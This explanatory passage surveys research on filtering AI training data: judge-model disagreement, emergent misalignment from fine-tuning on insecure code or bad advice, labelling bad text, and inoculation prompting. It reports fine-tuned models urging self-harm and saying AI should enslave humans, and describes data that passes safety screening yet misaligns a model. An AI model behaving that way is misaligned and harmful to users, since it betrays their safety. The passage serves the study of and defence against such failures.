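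Combining principles adds more discretion. Clifford and colleagues had a model judge each pair using the whole list of principles, and compared its judgments with a majority vote over the individual principles. The two methods agreed in 73% of cases. Rewriting weak principles and discarding the worst raised agreement to 78%. Models had derived all these principles from preference data, and many were narrow or vague, so a carefully written document might do better.

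An earlier version of OpenAI's Spec gave similar results. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three models judged whether 5,000 answers complied with that version. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and OpenAI's o3 35.5%. Their kappa was only 0.42. The researchers attributed most disagreements to different interpretations of the principles, not oversights. They had chosen scenarios that force a trade-off between values, so judges would probably agree more often on everyday requests. Still, a developer filtering borderline answers with one of these models would get noticeably different training data by switching to another.

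*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) reviews evidence that GPT-4, used as a judge, agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, but that model judges tend to favour longer answers, answers in certain positions and their own writing. It also cites a 2026 study in which judges of harmfulness sometimes did little better than chance on attacks unlike the material they were built for.

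Written principles therefore move most of the circularity into the judge's training rather than removing it. This is still progress, because outsiders can read and dispute a list of principles, which they cannot do with hundreds of thousands of labels. Developers can also find ambiguous principles by checking where judges disagree. Agreement is harder to interpret, because judges that learned from much the same web text may agree because of that shared training, not because they are right.

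### What a few bad examples can do

No filter catches everything, so it matters how much harm the remaining bad examples do. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not mention them. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. According to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, it encouraged users to harm themselves and declared that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment, and experts they surveyed before publication had not expected it.

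A control experiment is also relevant to filtering. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the broader misalignment did not appear, even though the code was still insecure, because the reason for writing it was innocent.

Later studies reproduced the effect, though not everywhere. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* produced it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. Its models gave coherent answers 99% of the time, compared with 67% in earlier work, so confusion cannot explain the bad answers. A sceptical commenter on the paper's online version pointed out that one 32-billion-parameter model misbehaved only 4–6% of the time on the original questions, and that the most dramatic figures depended on how researchers chose or formatted the questions.

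More recent results vary widely. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found a consistent effect in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. The models usually mastered the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the task performance.

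In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) suggest that some of this variation depends on how close a test question is to the training data. They trained six models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in twelve combinations, and tested them with 822 questions. Before training, they measured each question's distance from the training examples in the model's internal representation. Closer questions drew more malicious answers after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. Changing the format of the training data, for example by turning medical advice into code, cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. A language model scored the answers for malice, and its scores correlated only moderately with human ones (0.60). In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues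 (2026) also found that a model's internal response to a question before the harmful training helped to predict its answer afterwards.

Others explain emergent misalignment as a change of character. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) identified patterns of activity inside models that correspond to a misaligned persona and can control the behaviour. Li and colleagues object that instructing a model to play an evil character produces no such relation with distance. The disagreement matters for filtering because, if bad data changes the model's whole character, a small amount on any subject could affect all its behaviour. If the damage fades with distance, developers can concentrate on data close to the situations where good conduct matters most.

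Wang and colleagues' experiments also suggest that bad data written by people is less dangerous than synthetic data made to be bad. Synthetic bad advice caused broad misalignment, depending on how much of the dataset was bad. Human-written bad data caused it only when the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. About 200 good examples were enough to reverse the effect of training on insecure code.

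### Removing bad text or labelling it

Developers can also keep bad text and mark it as bad, as robotics researchers do with quality labels. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared several ways of using automatic scores for faults such as toxicity. One method removed low-scoring text, and another kept everything but put a good or bad marker before each passage. Prompting the models trained on marked text with the good marker reduced undesirable output by up to a factor of ten. Of the methods tested, labelling gave the best balance of conduct and ability, though the models were very small by current standards.

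Including bad text in pretraining data may make bad conduct easier to remove later. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) pretrained one-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of clean and toxic text. More toxic text made the models more toxic before any intervention. But it also gave them a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, so a later intervention could suppress toxic output with less damage to their abilities.

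Inoculation prompting applies a similar idea to fine-tuning. The developer keeps the bad examples but adds an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, then leaves the instruction out when using the model. Suppose a model normally gives an insecure answer a probability of 1%, but 50% when told to be malicious. Without the instruction, the training loss on that answer is −log 0.01 = 4.6, and training pushes the model strongly towards insecure code. With the instruction, the loss is only 0.7, so training changes the model less. Training can also link the insecure code to the instruction instead of making it a general habit, which fits Betley and colleagues' security-class result.

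How well the instruction works depends on its wording. In tests on insecure code, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that instructions mentioning "malice" almost completely prevented emergent misalignment, while those mentioning only "evil" were somewhat less effective. Misaligned answers were still easy to bring out in the inoculated models, and even the instruction "You write secure code" could trigger them.

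A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), tested the method on harmless traits, using 3,372 instructions split between training and testing. The training answers were playful and brief. When the researchers asked for brief answers during training, the model kept nearly all the playfulness but almost none of the brevity. The method was less reliable when they tried to keep empathy and remove playfulness. How strongly an instruction brought out a trait before training helped predict how well it would work, so developers can compare candidate instructions without training a model with each one.

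Inoculation does not require scoring each text, because one instruction can cover a whole dataset. But someone has to know which trait to name in the instruction. For example, a developer who had not noticed the security holes would have had no reason to write an instruction asking for malice.

### Harm that no single text contains

Emergent misalignment also shows why screening texts one at a time is not enough. One dataset that Li and colleagues used contains only unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. No reasonable filter for harmful content would remove such answers, yet training on them can cause misalignment. Anthropic researchers (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) have shown that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

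Texts that look harmless individually can add up. Suppose an adviser who doesn't care about the reader is 1.1 times as likely as one who does to give a slightly careless piece of advice. A single such piece is almost no evidence of indifference, and a filter that removed it would also remove a great deal of ordinary advice. But 100 independent pieces from the same source multiply the odds of indifference by 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000. A model trained on all of them can learn a pattern that a filter that scores each piece separately would miss.

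Developers can look for such patterns by training a model on the dataset and testing its conduct, much as robotics researchers judge demonstrations by the rollouts of a policy trained on them. The result depends heavily on the test questions. If Li and colleagues are right that misalignment weakens as questions get further from the training data, a model trained on bad medical advice could pass a general test of good conduct and still mislead patients.
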